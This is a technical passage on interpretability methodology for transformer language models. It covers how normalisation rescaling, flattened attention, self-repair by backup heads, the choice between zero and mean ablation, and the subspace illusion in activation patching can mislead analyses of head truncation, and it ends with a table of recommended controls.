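S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the edit, and D is the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit. With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and an S/S′ of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, although no other head or layer has changed its output. The gap between the logits of two leading candidates is a safer measure, because a 2% enlargement adds only 0.07 to a gap of 3.5. A stricter control is to record the normalisation scales in the unedited model and reuse them in the edited one.

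### Flatter attention

QK truncation can shrink score differences and so flatten a head's attention. With two keys, a score gap of 4 gives the higher-scoring key 98% of the attention, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The effect is larger in longer texts. If the right key scores 4 above each of twenty others, it gets 73% of the attention, and halving the gap reduces that to 27%.

The matching control is a full-rank head whose query weights and query bias are multiplied by a factor β below 1, chosen so that its scores vary as much across positions as the truncated head's do. The first token is best left out of this calculation because many heads give it an extreme score. If the rescaled head performs as badly as the truncated one, flat attention is enough to explain the damage.

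The reverse test multiplies the truncated head's scores by 1/β. This restores the attention if the right position still ranks first. If truncation has given a wrong position a slightly higher score, sharpening the scores makes the error worse, which suggests that the deleted components helped distinguish the positions.

An edit can also change where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) separates out this effect with a method called pattern-preserving ablation. As in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, the researchers saved the attention patterns from one run and reused them in a second, but they removed the chosen heads before the second run. Removing a head could then affect the values that later heads copied but not where they attended. In that study, the method gave much the same results as ordinary ablation.

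The two methods should give different results for a previous-token head such as 4.11 in GPT-2 small. If truncating its OV matrix stops induction heads from finding the right position, replaying their original attention patterns should repair most of the damage. For a QK edit, the replay should cover every head except the edited one, because replaying that head's original pattern would undo the edit.

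### Compensation by other parts of the model

The best-known case of compensation comes from the task with the two names. Wang and colleagues removed all three mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. They then found eight backup heads that had replaced much of the mover heads' contribution. Four of these closely resembled the original mover heads. The others behaved differently, and two of them normally copied the wrong name. They suggested that dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, had made GPT-2 robust to such removals, but they did not test this.

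Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in the same circuit. Removing the three mover heads lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the mover heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57.

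A small effect therefore shows that the model can work without the deleted part, but not that it normally does. Someone who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the mover heads hardly matter.

Some compensation doesn't involve backup heads. Two late heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of a name that earlier parts of the model already predict. When the mover heads are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, so the correct name's logit partly recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in this circuit to them.

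#### How common compensation is

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation, or self-repair, on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

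Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the original loss, so the prediction improved. A slight improvement after truncation is therefore weak evidence that the deleted components were harmful.

Damaging a head without removing it, which is closer to truncation, can also trigger repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied both heads with weights rounded to 4 bits and heads removed completely. It separated the release of suppression from the response of all other components. With ten heads removed, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from the other components. With twenty or more removed, the other components' response was at least twice as large as the release of suppression.

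Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on for self-repair to happen. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ in those neurons from its normal value (1) through no signal (0) to the signal for the opposite answer (−1), and measured how much later components contributed:

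$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" means the part that does not depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal in the unedited model, so weakening the signal reduces that opposition. Of the 81 neurons and singular directions tested, 52 had a clearly negative slope and 16 a clearly positive one. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values well.

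If this holds for truncation, compensation should grow in proportion to the signal removed and will hide part of the effect of even a mild truncation. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, though seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2's name-selection circuit also fitted the pattern. A group that already contributes 0.57 is at least partly active, although Gong and colleagues call the backups in that circuit dormant.

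Estimates of how much normalisation contributes to self-repair differ. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5%. One reason may be that Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream vector, whereas deleting a signal usually does. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their measured growth in importance.

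#### Measuring the repair

An editor can estimate the hidden part of an effect in three steps:

1. Measure the truncated head's direct effect on the right logit before and after the edit, using the original normalisation scale for both.
2. Subtract the change in direct effect from the total change in the logit. The result is the self-repair.
3. Hold the components suspected of compensating at their original outputs and measure the total change again.

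Holding fixed *everything* after the edited head would be a mistake for most early heads. Head 4.11, for example, helps with induction only through later heads, so that test would make it look useless.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the original model and once with the first group of heads removed. Heads whose effect is larger the second time are likely backups. Ranking heads by this increase recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best ranking based only on the original model scored 0.67. This gap is expected because, in the original model, a backup that does nothing until another head is removed looks the same as an irrelevant head.

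The method was much less precise elsewhere. In twelve tests that included induction and duplicate-token heads, its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method can help choose which heads to hold fixed, but the third step is needed to confirm the choice.

### Zero and mean ablation can disagree

A truncated head is usually compared with a fully ablated one, but the result of full ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both the average and the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

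The strongest OV component of head 11.7 writes about 17 units with either kind of pronoun prompt. Zero ablation would remove all 17 units, while mean ablation would remove almost nothing. If zero ablation does great damage and mean ablation does none, later layers probably depend on this constant output, even though it carries little information.

Zeroing can even act as a false signal. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value v on the same scale as before:

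$$\lambda = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here m is the midpoint between a component's activity on a prompt and on its opposite, and Δ is the opposite prompt's activity minus the original's. If a component's activity is 12 for true statements and 10 for false ones, setting it to m = 11 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives λ = −11 for a true statement, which is in the same direction from the midpoint as the normal "false" signal but eleven times as far. A later layer that reads this component could then make the model more likely to answer "false" in every case.

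Rushing and Nanda studied a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could compensate for ablation. They found that zeroing the head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation can change the norm of the residual stream more than other ablation methods do, and so distort normalisation more.

A weakness of mean ablation is that it preserves whatever is constant in the text used for the average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names. Their ordinary test sentences all repeat a name, so an average over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. For the same reason, an editor testing an induction head should average over text without repeated sequences.

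The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing the output with an optimised constant. Its version of zero ablation skips the first position, because heads may attend there when no other token stands out.

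OV truncation amounts to zero ablation of the deleted components. Adding their average output to the bias, as recommended earlier for choosing k, turns it into mean ablation. If the two versions give different results, both are worth reporting.

### The subspace illusion

The controls so far concern the size of an effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case in which the effect is real but the explanation is wrong. The experiments use activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into a run on another. Patching a subspace may change the answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model normally uses that subspace to produce the answer.

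Their toy network shows how. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal travels only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

We can patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ by taking its value from a run with x = 5 and inserting it into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in h₁ to change h₂, a connection that doesn't exist in the original network. This makes the patch appear to locate where the network stores x, even though h₃ never changed.

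Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched the feed-forward sublayer of layer 8 for a direction that would switch the model's answer between the two names, even though that sublayer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task. They tested each direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. In the table, a gap reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong name.

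| Part patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Illusory direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Merullo and colleagues' inhibition components | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction in the residual stream that most changes the mover heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
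| Direction in the residual stream optimised to change the answer | 140.7% | 74.8% |

If a direction loses nearly all its effect when its inactive part is removed, that is a warning sign. Removing that part barely weakened the optimised direction in the residual stream, which still reduced the gap by 127.5%. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect than the illusory one after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

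#### Two replies

Merullo and colleagues answered the concern with the signal-swapping experiment described earlier, comparing its 97.5% and 35% with baselines of −8% and 0% from patching the whole feed-forward layer. Those baselines are easy to beat. The illusory direction itself is a fairer comparison, and the components scored well above its 46.7% and 4.2%. The components also come from heads known to take part in the task, and Merullo and colleagues selected them because the mover head reads them. The illusion is therefore an unlikely explanation here, though they could have tested it more directly by removing the part of each direction that the mover head can't read and patching again.

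Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They think these directions reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many dimensions. They also consider a 4.2% switching rate a failure to find any structure, since their own searches often reach rates above 80%. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% reduction large for one component, because several such components together could change the answer.

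Wu and colleagues also show that the test for inactive parts can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after they remove the part of h₃ that can't affect the output. The output is 1.8 only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5, but does the same for the illusory direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, whose output is a single number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer writes to 768 dimensions.

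#### Does the illusion affect weight edits?

Projection edits can point to the wrong mechanism if the subspace comes from an unrestricted search. In the toy network, keeping only the illusory direction gives hidden values (x/2, x/2, 0) and an output of x. Removing that direction gives (x/2, −x/2, x) and an output of zero. The direction looks both sufficient and necessary, yet the original signal went through h₃. The keep and remove edits used on repeated tokens can therefore agree with each other and still be misleading if their subspace was found by such a search.

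Makelov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, its edits closely resembled an intervention on one illusory direction. It is a mistake to infer from such an edit that the layer had stored the fact, but they don't object to the edit itself, since its purpose is to change the model.

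Truncation by a head's own SVD carries less risk. It only removes components of the existing matrix, so an OV edit can't make the head write along a direction it didn't already use. The SVD also doesn't search for directions that change the answer. In the toy network, the first layer's only singular output direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and keeping it leaves everything unchanged. An optimised subspace can make the head write along new directions unless the search stays within the head's own output directions.

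Truncation can expose effects that normally cancel. Suppose a head writes 3 along one output direction and −3 along another, and a later head reads the sum. The later head normally receives 0 from this head, but it receives 3 if truncation deletes the second component. Deleting both components would reveal the cancellation, because the later head would again receive 0. QK components can also cancel when their contributions to an attention score have opposite signs.

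### Choosing controls

Random subspaces used as controls should come from the head's 64-dimensional output space. A random 16-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small's whole residual stream captures only about 2% of a typical output's energy, so almost any edit would beat it. One drawn from within the head's output space captures about 25% if the output is spread evenly across that space. A single draw isn't enough for the comparison, but an edit that is no better than random has only a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of 20 draws.

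Random heads used as a baseline also need to be chosen carefully. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the mover heads in depth, damage to task performance and change in the model's output. Removing these groups did not reveal the backup heads, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage the removal did. In the study of Llama 3.1 8B, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a single random group could have given a misleading baseline.

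| Control | How to run it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | Keep k random directions from the head's own space, at least 20 times | Whether any k directions would do |
| Complementary subspace | Delete the k chosen directions and keep the rest | Whether the rest can also support the behaviour |
| Random heads | Make the same edit in heads of similar depth and importance | Whether any similar disturbance has this effect |
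| Matched norm | Scale the full head's output by c, or its attention scores by β | Whether a weaker output or flatter attention explains the result |
| Several seeds | Repeat with new samples of prompts, random subspaces and random heads | Whether the result is larger than chance variation |
| Held-out prompts | Choose the directions and k on one set, then test on new tokens, names and templates | Whether the choice fits only the prompts used to make it |
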